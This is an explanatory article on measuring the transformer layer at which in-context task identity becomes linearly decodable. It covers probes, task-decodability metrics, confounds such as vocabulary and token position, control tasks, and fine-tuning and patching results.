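# Where Task Identity Becomes Linearly Decodable Across Transformer Layers

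## What does it mean to read a task from a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It can often do a task shown only in its prompt. For example, given a few words paired with their opposites, it can supply the opposite of a new word. This is called in-context learning (ICL), and it does not change the model's weights. The model computes its prediction in a series of layers, and at some layer the intermediate results, called activations, must begin to differ depending on which task the examples show. To find that layer, researchers record the activations after each layer and train a linear classifier to identify the task from them. If the classifier succeeds at a layer, the task is "linearly decodable" there. This claim is narrower than it sounds because of how the model processes text.

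### From text to hidden states

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model gives each token a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers, and keeps one vector per token from the first layer to the last. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

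A layer adds to the vector and overwrites nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update (leaving out a normalization step) as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention term has gone in. The attention term is the sum of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, and writes a weighted mixture of what it finds there into the current token's vector. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. So attention is the only route by which anything about one token reaches another, and because the heads look only backwards, the last token of a prompt is the only one that can draw on all of it.

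After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state with an unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary to get a score, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same vectors to the hidden state at an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that these predictions converge fairly steadily on the final answer in GPT-2, but that the method works poorly on some later models, including BLOOM. Middle layers need not store information in the form that the unembedding step uses.

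### One prompt, three labels

Take the prompt

> hot: cold, big: small, wet:

The pairs "hot: cold" and "big: small" are the demonstrations, and "wet" is the query. The colons and commas are format tokens, which only mark where inputs and outputs begin and end. The last colon is the answer position, since the model's prediction at that token is its answer, which should be "dry". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) writes such a prompt as [(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), x_q], where N is the number of demonstrations (here 2), and leaves out the correct answer y_q.

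Researchers usually apply a classifier to the hidden state at that last colon, and the classifier could read quite different things from it. Small changes to the prompt distinguish them.

| Prompt | Task identity | Right answer | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot: cold, big: small, wet: | antonym | dry | an English word |
| hot: cold, big: small, tall: | antonym | short | an English word |
| froid: cold, petit: small, sec: | French-to-English translation | dry | an English word |
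| hot (a) warm (b) cold: b, wet (a) dry (b) damp: | antonym | a, for "dry" | an option letter |

Swapping "wet" for "tall" in the antonym prompt changes the answer from "dry" to "short" but not the task. The French prompt changes only the task and keeps the demonstrated outputs, the correct answer and the format. A classifier that distinguishes "dry" from "short" within the antonym task measures what researchers call separability, not task identity.

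Output format is the easiest of these labels to overlook. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, wrote prompts for seven relations, including antonyms, in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. For each relation and format, they built a function vector, a task representation that sums the outputs of the attention heads with the largest effect on the answer. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between the open-ended and multiple-choice versions. They then added the antonym vectors separately to Llama 3.1 70B's hidden state as the model processed the query "salty". The vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53. Labeling both vectors "antonym" would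 leave out this effect of output format.

Demonstrations present a task together with its labels, input type and format. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that performance drops only slightly when random labels replace the correct ones, as long as the examples still show the set of possible labels, the kind of input and the format. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divided the benefit of demonstrations on nine classification datasets into using permitted labels, writing them in the expected form, and choosing better among them. Much of the gain came from the first two. Choosing better contributed little, and on every dataset its contribution was negative for at least one model. This matters for probing because a sentiment prompt always calls for words like "positive" and "negative", while a topic prompt never does. A classifier that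 seems to recognize the sentiment task may be relying on the expected output words, and whether that counts as recognizing the task is partly a matter of definition.

One vector can hold all of this at once, in proportions that change with depth. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) regressed each hidden state on the task label, the current token and the model's own output scores. The share of variance that only the task label explained was 3 to 5% at layers 0 and 1, rose to about 70% at layers 2 and 3, and fell to about 42% by layer 5 as the signal for the next token grew.

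### The probe

The standard instrument is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, developed on image classifiers. For a hidden state h it computes

p(task | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

With K candidate tasks and a hidden state h of d numbers, W has K rows of d weights, and b has one offset per task. A task's score is the dot product of its row with h, plus its offset. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for antonym, synonym and translation therefore become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the probe predicts "antonym". The probe is called linear because the boundary between any two tasks is flat.

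Training adjusts the probe's W and b on labeled hidden states and leaves the language model frozen. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The researcher fits a new W and b at every layer, since the tasks may well lie along different directions in layer 12 than in layer 11. This gives one accuracy per layer.

The formula is not specific to tasks. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) used the same one for an "answer probe" on the last token of a query and for a "fact probe" on a token that names an entity within the query, each trained on its own labels. The formula also closely resembles the logit lens, except that the probe learns its weights, while the lens takes them from the model's output step. Learning the weights can make a large difference. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied models navigating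 a small grid and tried to decode which of four possible moves would come next. At layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, a refined variant of the logit lens picked the right move 27% of the time, barely better than guessing. A linear probe at that layer reached 80% on the positions the researchers selected.

An accuracy means little without the chance level, which for K equally common tasks is 1/K. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, had their probes choose among 14 tasks, so guessing would score about 7%. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) used two copying tasks, where guessing gives 50%. A score of 60% would be impressive in the first setting and meager in the second. (Chance is itself only the crudest baseline, since the wording of a prompt can give the task away.)

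The accuracy also has to be measured on held-out examples, which the probe never saw in training. For each combination of layer and token, Li and colleagues used 100 hidden states per task, or 1,400 in all, and set aside a quarter for testing. The remaining 1,050 training examples are fewer than the coordinates in each hidden state, which number more than two thousand in the Gemma models they studied. A linear classifier with more coordinates than examples can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones, so perfect accuracy on the training examples would be worthless as evidence.

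### Decodable, present, used

A board-game model shows best how to read the resulting curve, and also what it can miss. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which discs change color during play. Linear probes did poorly at reading the board from its hidden states, and small nonlinear networks did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed the labels, asking whether a disc belonged to the player about to move instead of whether it was black or white. The accuracies, in percent, at eight successive depths were:

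| Depth | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The onset layer is the first layer at which a probe passes a stated accuracy threshold. For the mine/yours probe, the onset is depth 2 with a 95% threshold and depth 4 with a 99% threshold, so an onset is not very informative without its threshold. Accuracy peaks at depth 6 but changes by less than a percentage point from depth 4 onward, and this plateau makes the exact location of the peak close to arbitrary. To compare models of different sizes, researchers often convert layer numbers to relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of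 layers.

The black/white results show that information can be present in a layer without being fully linearly decodable. The nonlinear probe recovers the colors almost perfectly, but the linear probe reaches only 75%. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. No flat boundary can separate black from white under this rule, even when ownership and turn are each perfectly readable. The linear probe's 75% is also below the 80% that Garg (2026) calculated in *How High Is 0.6?* for a baseline that gives each disc the color of the player who placed it and ignores flips.

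Alain and Bengio make the same point with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the file's raw bytes contains the same information as the picture, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to react. A network's later layers likewise cannot add information about the input (the data processing inequality), but they can make the class easier to read. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

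In a language model, a probe usually reads the vector at one token, not the whole input. Before the first layer, the vector at the final colon of "hot: cold, big: small, wet:" is just the vector for a colon, the same as in a synonym prompt of equal length. Attention heads have to bring the task information there from earlier tokens. If the task only becomes decodable in a late layer, the information may have arrived late, or it may have arrived early in a form that no linear boundary can separate. A linear probe cannot distinguish these cases.

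There is still a good reason to prefer linear probes. Attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, so the next layer could in principle extract in one step anything that a linear probe can. A more powerful probe may compute the property itself, in which case its success reflects the probe as much as the model.

A probe shows only that later layers could in principle use the information it decodes. Barez and colleagues stress that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe perfectly distinguished a navigation task from a Boolean one at every layer, but the single direction with the strongest effect on behavior distinguished them only 54% of the time, which was below the average for random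 directions.

We have to intervene on a model to find out what information it uses. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. For example, Opiełka and colleagues take attention-head outputs from prompts like "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" and insert them into a run on the scrambled prompt "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". If this raises the probability of "dirty", the inserted activation has a causal effect on the answer.

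## How is the layer measured, and what can mislead the measurement?

Before researchers intervene on a model, they usually score every layer by how well it separates the tasks. They then report either the first layer whose score passes a threshold or the layer with the best score. Different scoring methods can give different layers for the same hidden states. The result can also change with the choice of tasks and the token at which the hidden state is read.

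### Four ways to score a layer

Most studies use logistic regression as the linear probe. They usually standardize each coordinate of the hidden states before fitting, because the coordinates can differ greatly in scale, and penalize large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit noise. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which examines what models store about the characters in a word, does both. Such a probe can use any direction in the space, even one that accounts for a tiny share of the variation between hidden states. Its accuracy is high whenever a flat boundary separates the tasks, however narrow the gap.

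Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, used a simpler nearest-centroid classifier. For each task t they averaged the hidden states into a centroid μ_t, then assigned a new state h to the task with the smallest distance ‖h − μ_t‖. The square of this distance is

‖h‖² − 2μ_t·h + ‖μ_t‖²

Since ‖h‖² is the same for every task, the nearest-centroid classifier chooses the task with the largest μ_t·h − ½‖μ_t‖². It is therefore also linear, with the centroids as its weights. It cannot learn to ignore a direction in which the states vary for reasons unrelated to the task, such as the topic of the query. When that variation is large, a logistic probe can decode the task at a layer where the nearest-centroid classifier fails.

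Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, introduced task decodability (TD). For every task, they collect 100 hidden states at the token just before the answer. They then predict each state's task as the most common one among the 10 other states nearest to it, and TD is the share of correct predictions. This method does not require a flat boundary between tasks, so a task whose states form two separate clusters can still score well. A high TD therefore does not guarantee that a linear probe would succeed, and a probe may succeed despite a low TD because plain distance gives full weight to variation unrelated to the task.

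Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, describe the geometry directly and classify nothing. For N hidden states h_{i,t} from task t with mean h̄_t, the spread within the task is

var_t = (1/N) Σ_i ‖h_{i,t} − h̄_t‖²

and the task-distance normalized variance of the layer is

TDNV = Σ_t Σ_{t′≠t} (var_t + var_{t′}) / (2‖h̄_t − h̄_{t′}‖²)

Each term in TDNV divides the average spread of two tasks by the squared distance between their centers, so a low value means tight clusters that lie far apart. TDNV sums these terms over ordered pairs of tasks, so two tasks give 2 terms and five tasks give 20. Values from task sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and TDNV has no chance level to compare them with.

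### A worked example

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, and the states of two tasks formed round, normally distributed clusters of equal size. At three successive layers the clusters might look like this:

| Layer | Distance between centers | Variance within each task | Best linear accuracy | TDNV per ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 92% | 0.25 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.031 |
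| C | 4 | 2 | 98% | 0.125 |

At layer A, the variance of 1 divides equally between the two coordinates, so the standard deviation along the line joining the centers is √0.5, or about 0.71. The best boundary runs halfway between the centers, 1 unit or 1.41 standard deviations from each, so 92% of a normal distribution lies on the correct side. The boundary is 4 standard deviations from each center at layer B and 2 at layer C. TDNV at layer A is (1 + 1) / (2 × 2²) = 0.25 for each ordered pair.

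Accuracy is already high at A and hardly changes afterward. TDNV falls to an eighth of its value at B and then quadruples by C, tracing the U shape that Jiang and colleagues report for real models. Both measures are needed to see that the task stays readable from A onward while the model compresses it up to B and then loosens it. Between B and C each cluster spreads out, perhaps because the states take on information about the individual query, but the gap between clusters remains wide enough for a flat boundary.

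The two scores can diverge much further in higher dimensions. TDNV counts spread in every direction, while only spread across the boundary can lower a linear probe's accuracy. For round clusters in d dimensions with a TDNV of r per ordered pair, the boundary lies √d / (2√r) standard deviations from each center. With d = 2,000 and r = 100, that distance is 2.2 standard deviations, and the best linear split is still right about 99% of the time. Real clusters are not round, and a probe needs enough data to find the best split. Still, the calculation is a reason not to read too much into any fixed value of TDNV. Jiang and colleagues take values below 1 to mean that the tasks remain distinguishable, but a linear probe might distinguish them at values far above 1.

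### How ordinary choices move the layer

In the worked example, the onset layer is A if the threshold is 90% and B if it is 95%. Sampling error adds to the ambiguity. Li and colleagues tested each of their 14-task probes on 350 held-out states, so an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and two neighboring layers could easily fall on opposite sides of a 95% threshold by chance.

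Reporting the peak layer instead introduces a different bias, because the highest of many noisy accuracies is probably inflated by chance. *Character Information in Language Models* corrects for this by dividing the data into three groups of words, choosing the layer that does best on two of them, and reporting that layer's accuracy on the third. Averaged by task, the uncorrected peak accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the corrected one. That difference is small, but it is enough to move the peak from one end of a plateau to the other. The paper's preliminary runs also sampled every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. The final runs used twelve evenly spaced layers per model, which is fairer but locates an onset only to within about 9% of the model's depth.

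The number of tasks affects the measured onset even when the model stays the same. Adding a third cluster at layer A of the example, in line with the other two and 2 units beyond one of them, gives the middle cluster a neighbor on each side. Its points can then be misclassified in either direction, and the average accuracy of the best boundaries drops from 92% to just under 90%. With a 90% threshold, the onset moves from A to B.

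Similar tasks are harder to tell apart, so a set that mixes antonyms, translation and counting will give an earlier onset than a set of similar tasks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that TD is meaningful only if the tasks are similar enough to confuse. They use two families of tasks. In one, the model must return the first word in a sentence that is a particular part of speech, such as a noun or verb. In the other, it must combine two five-digit binary numbers under a hidden rule such as AND or XOR.

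More demonstrations also make the task easier to decode. Jiang and colleagues found that TDNV fell at every layer as they added demonstrations, and that at the most compressed layer the variance within a task shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of demonstrations. In the worked example, if the centers did not move, four times as many demonstrations would reduce the variance at layer A from 1 to 0.25 and raise the accuracy from 92% to 99.8%. The onset at a 95% threshold would then move from B to A. An onset layer measured with five demonstrations is therefore hard to compare with one measured with 20.

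### Words that give the task away

The most serious distortion comes from vocabulary. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify each token from its own hidden state at each layer. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle of the network, and partly recovered later. If a task set pairs English antonyms with French-to-English translation, a probe can separate the two tasks by detecting French words, most easily in the early layers. Task identity will then seem decodable before the model has related any input to its output.

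How soon this happens depends on what the probe reads. Some researchers use mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt. Before the first layer, that average is a blend of the vectors for the prompt's words, so tasks with different vocabularies are decodable at layer 0 without any computation. A probe on the final colon can't detect those differences until attention has moved information there from the other tokens. Pooling also changed the shape of the curve in a test by Rizwan and colleagues, who checked whether hidden states place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence that shares its words but not its meaning. The success rate for averaged states often dipped in the middle layers before recovering, while the rate for the last token stalled or rose slowly over the same range.

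Cheng and Zhang's results depend heavily on which token is measured. They compared eight tasks, so guessing would score 12.5%, and used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The nearest-centroid classifier scored 100% at layers 4, 12 and 20 when applied to the last token of the demonstrations or to a separator token, but 62.5%, 83.3% and 75.0% when applied to the first token of the query. Depending on the token, a researcher could report an onset by layer 4 or no onset at all. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because demonstrations end with an output, such as "CAT" for the uppercase task or "10" for doubling a number, and the identity of that token already narrows down the task.

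Training a classifier only on which words occur in a query is one way to measure how much the words alone reveal. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared such a classifier with probes trained on hidden states to identify which capabilities a user's query calls for. On ordinary test queries, the Llama 3.1 8B probes were 94% accurate and the word-based classifier was 83% accurate. On 220 queries with misleading wording, their accuracy fell to 60% and 39%, respectively. The hidden states evidently hold more than a list of words, but the 94% alone would have greatly exaggerated how much more. Probing the embeddings that enter the first layer serves the same purpose, because any accuracy there comes from the input tokens alone.

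A stronger remedy is to give every task the same inputs. In one of Jiang and colleagues' sets, each prompt ends with the same query letter, and only the demonstrations indicate whether the model should copy it, capitalize it or move along the alphabet. The demonstrated outputs can still differ, since only the capitalizing tasks use capital letters.

Tasks that use the same symbols may still be separable by how often each symbol appears. Han and colleagues' binary-number tasks use only zeros and ones, and include a "Null" task whose outputs are random digits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AND and OR tasks formed clear clusters, while XOR and XNOR overlapped with Null. Han and colleagues suggest that AND and OR are more familiar to the model from its training text. A simpler possibility is that the model represents only the share of ones in the demonstrated outputs. If the input digits are random, that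 share is 25% for AND and NOR, 75% for OR and NAND, and 50% for XOR, XNOR and Null, which would produce the same overlap. Comparing AND with NOR would be a useful test, because a model that represented only the share of ones could not distinguish them.

Prompt length is another surface cue, since inputs in one task may split into more tokens than inputs in another. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the last token of a programming prompt to predict whether the model's code would work, and found that length alone predicted success better than chance. It therefore regressed each of the 2,560 hidden-state coordinates on prompt length, using only the training data, and probed the residuals, which removes only a linear effect of length.

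Held-out prompts are a weak test if the same words appear in the training data. *Character Information in Language Models* therefore keeps all prompts about one query word in the same group. Test prompts also need different phrasing from the training prompts, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows with probes for whether a factual statement is true. On affirmative sentences like those in their training data, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated versions of the sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones, and only probes from the middle layers handled both. The in-distribution test therefore placed the onset of truth decoding far too early. An equivalent test for task identity would train a probe on prompts like "hot: cold" and test it on the same relation in a different template.

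### Control tasks and selectivity

Giving a probe a task that only memorization can solve shows directly how much it could achieve by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

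Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The figures for the linear probe were:

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy on real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Probes are more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to probes using word identity as a shortcut to the tag, since word identity is easier to read from layer 1. Judged by accuracy alone, layer 2 would seem almost no better than an untrained network.

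A control task for task identity could assign a random task to each query word. If "wet" is assigned "translation," every prompt that ends in "wet:" carries that label, whatever its demonstrations show. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts instead gives the same word conflicting labels, which leaves the probe nothing to memorize, so accuracy on held-out prompts should drop to chance. If it does not, something is wrong with the data split or the scoring. The control task works only when test words also occur in training. With fully held-out words, control accuracy also falls to chance, and selectivity provides no further information.

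Researchers can design the random labels to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a written-out chain of reasoning would lead the model to the right answer when patched into another run. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper used two controls, one that gave all the states at a position the same random label and a second that shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the true labels beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

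*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the logic of control tasks. Its probing method reached 74% on randomly assigned part-of-speech tags. By that logic, this would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise.

The objection is that a hidden state that records the word already contains what a probe needs to look up its random tag, so high control accuracy may reflect the model as much as the probe. This makes selectivity a weaker test of probes. The problem matters less when comparing layers with one kind of probe, where the aim is to find the layers where this lookup shortcut is available.

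### Testing a probe on other layers

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a direction that encodes the task at layer 8 should still encode it at layer 12, unless the layers in between cancel or obscure it. Researchers can check this by fitting a probe at one layer and applying it unchanged to another.

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, used short stories that varied the ingredients of jealousy, such as whether a rival outperforms the narrator. For each ingredient, they took the average difference between 200 pairs of stories as the probe's direction, and they kept both stories of a pair on the same side of the data split. Accuracy was close to 100% in the middle and late layers of all eight models. For some ingredients, accuracy also peaked in very early layers, but the probes from those layers did poorly when applied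 to later ones. Shou and Guan suspect that the early probes relied on surface features such as sentence length. If so, an onset taken from the first peak would show where a surface feature becomes decodable, not where the ingredient does.

However, poor transfer may have other causes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found two families of probe directions nearly at right angles, one in layers 2 to 17 and the other in layers 29 to 59. Probes transferred well within the late family but poorly between the two families. The model may represent the same property differently in its early and late layers.

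A probe trained on one layer can do worse than guessing on another. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, trained probes on early layers to predict whether a model would answer a logic question correctly. On late layers, these probes were wrong about 86% of the time in both Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B-It, whereas a probe that had only picked up noise would be wrong about 50% of the time. Yuan and Vlachos caution that a general shift in the activations between layers could contribute to the errors.

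Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* that the code itself changes across layers. They trained a probe on layers 20 to 31 to distinguish two word orders in Greek. On early layers, it classified 99.3% of the sentences with the less usual order as having the usual one. This is weak evidence by itself, because the probe also classified 98.0% of the sentences with the usual order that way, and a uniform shift in the activations would push both groups toward the same answer. AUROC is better evidence because it depends only on how the probe ranks the sentences, and it was below chance. The probe's weights also changed sign around layer 22. However, the probe's input was only four summary statistics of each layer's activations, so the result may not apply to probes on full hidden states.

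A failed transfer thus shows that an early probe and a late one rely on different things, but not that the early one relies on an artifact. Determining that requires the baselines and matched inputs described above.

### Choosing a layer without a full sweep

A full sweep requires training a probe for every layer, and often for every token position too. TDNV takes less compute because it needs task labels but no training. Jiang and colleagues found that the layer with the lowest TDNV also had the hidden states that worked best as task vectors. Researchers otherwise find that layer by patching each layer in turn.

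Dimofte and colleagues removed the need for labels as well. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a refined logit lens that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It estimates how a small change at a middle layer would alter the final layer, then applies the unembedding vectors. The J-lens was barely better than guessing at naming the next move in the grid world, but it was more useful for finding which layer to probe. Dimofte and colleagues listed several hundred tokens related to direction, such as "left" and its translations, and measured the total probability the J-lens gave them. They called the logarithm of this total "loudness" and selected the layer with the highest average loudness.

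In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe reached 80.0% accuracy at the loudest layer, layer 15. The best layer in a full sweep was 17, with 81.8%, and accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20. Dimofte and colleagues concede that choosing the loudest layer was not clearly better here than choosing the middle one. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the loudest layer was also the most decodable, but they measured loudness at only nine layers.

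Loudness was more useful for choosing tokens. At every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, probes were 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate on the loudest tokens than on random ones, a far larger gap than between layers 15 and 17. Extending the method to task identity would need a word list for each task, which is easy to imagine for translation but much harder for "next letter."

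## At which layers can tasks shown by examples be told apart?

Tasks are usually easiest to tell apart near the middle of the network when they all take the same kind of input and researchers read the hidden state just before the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Han and colleagues found that task decodability (TD) peaked at layer 15 for one family of tasks and layer 13 for another (relative depths of 0.47 and 0.41). Other studies found tasks well separated within the first few layers, or best separated near the last. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared and how they scored it.

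### Twelve tasks with matched inputs

Han and colleagues built their part-of-speech tasks from Wall Street Journal sentences in the Penn Treebank, where every word is labeled with its part of speech. They kept only sentences that contain a noun, an adjective, a verb, an adverb, a preposition and a pronoun, so any of the six tasks could apply to any sentence. The binary-number family has six operators: AND, NAND, OR, NOR, XOR and XNOR. Each family also has a Null class, which has no rule to find because it pairs the inputs with a random word or random digits.

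With four demonstrations per prompt, TD at the best layer averaged 0.68 for parts of speech and 0.43 for the operators. Guessing among seven classes would score 0.14, so the hidden states clearly contain some information about the task, but many of them are mixed in with states from other tasks.

In the operator prompts, four demonstrations with five-digit numbers show the operator applied to 20 pairs of digits. If the digits are random, the chance that any of the four possible pairs (00, 01, 10 and 11) is missing is only about 1%. The demonstrations therefore nearly always determine the operator, so the low score must come from the hidden states or from the way TD reads them.

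Some tasks separate much better than others. With ten demonstrations, Noun and Pronoun formed distinct clusters, as did AND and OR, while Adjective, Preposition, XOR and XNOR still overlapped with Null. For the operators, the average TD is surprisingly close to what we would expect if the model represented only the share of ones in the demonstrated outputs. A classifier given only the exact share would have to guess between AND and NOR, between OR and NAND, and among XOR, XNOR and Null, so it would be right 3/7 of the time, or 0.43. The match may be a coincidence, since 20 output digits give only a rough estimate of the share. But Han and colleagues found AND, NAND, OR and NOR ahead of XOR and XNOR in Gemma-2 at three sizes and in Llama-3.1-70B. Their explanation, familiarity from the training text, does not fit that very well, because XOR is probably at least as common in text as NOR.

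Tasks with a higher TD also tended to have higher accuracy, measured by exact match with the correct answer. The tasks that overlapped with Null mostly had low accuracy and gained less from extra demonstrations. The trend also appeared in the Gemma-2 models, Llama-3.1-70B and Mamba-2 8B, a recurrent model. But each family has only six tasks, so each correlation is based on very few points, and a task's difficulty could lower both its TD and its accuracy.

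Han and colleagues therefore changed the hidden states at the layer where TD peaked. Patching in the average state from prompts where the model had inferred the task correctly improved performance by up to about 14% on well-separated tasks such as Noun and AND, but by only about 2% on tasks that overlapped with Null. Patching in the average Null state reduced performance by up to about 15% on the well-separated tasks and about 6% on the overlapping ones.

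They also tracked TD through the training of OLMo-7B, whose developers released intermediate checkpoints. Between 1,000 and 500,000 training steps, TD and accuracy rose together fairly gradually. This is consistent with better task representations producing better answers, but nearly every ability of a language model improves over that period.

### What fine-tuning the first ten layers changed

If early layers work out the task and later ones carry it out, training the early layers should help more. Han and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They trained one model per family on 10,000 samples, changing either the first ten layers or the last ten. In a separate test without training, they named the task in the prompt. The results with four demonstrations were:

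| Llama-3.1-8B | TD, parts of speech | Accuracy, parts of speech | TD, operators | Accuracy, operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

The first ten layers were clearly the better place to train. But the TD in the third row could not have changed, because Han and colleagues measured it at layers 15 and 13, and training the last ten layers (23 to 32) has no effect on earlier layers.

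In that row, training the last ten layers raised accuracy on the operators from 26.2% to 66.3%, while TD stayed at 0.43. The later layers must have obtained the operator from information that TD does not measure. This information could lie at the answer position, along a direction that accounts for little of the variation between states. A nearest-neighbor method would miss such a direction, but a linear probe might find it. Or the later attention heads could have read the operator from the demonstrations, whose hidden states remain available at every layer.

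The last row shows the reverse. Naming the part of speech raised TD to 0.97, yet the model still answered only 34.4% of the prompts correctly. Recognizing that the task is "find the first adjective" does not help much if the model is bad at finding adjectives. (Part of this rise in TD is also artificial. Han and colleagues warn that the prompts now differ in their wording, and TD on the operators was high from the first layers.)

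So TD at the best layer is a poor guide to whether the task information is available to the model at all. The gain from training the first ten layers is also hard to attribute to task recognition alone, since those layers also process the query and all later layers depend on their output.

### A small model with a known hidden task

Han and colleagues built a setting where they could calculate what a model would do if it failed to recognize the task, which is hard to determine for natural tasks. They trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts whose inputs are lists of 16 random numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, plus a little noise. Only four of the 16 weights are nonzero, and they are in one of four non-overlapping sets of positions. The hidden task is which set is in use.

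A model that has identified the set has only four weights to estimate, so about four examples should be enough, while a model that has not identified it may need as many as 16 examples. The error after each example therefore shows which method the model is using.

Early in training, the hidden states for different tasks were mixed together, and the errors resembled those of a regression on all 16 inputs. Then one task separated, and its error fell abruptly. Once all four had separated, the model came close to the best possible four-weight regression on each. In the trained model, the tasks were clearly separate from layer 5 onward, a relative depth of 0.42. That is close to the peak in Llama-3.1-8B, but here the separation lasted through the final layer. Replacing the layer-5 states with the average for a different task increased the error, so the later layers depend on those states.

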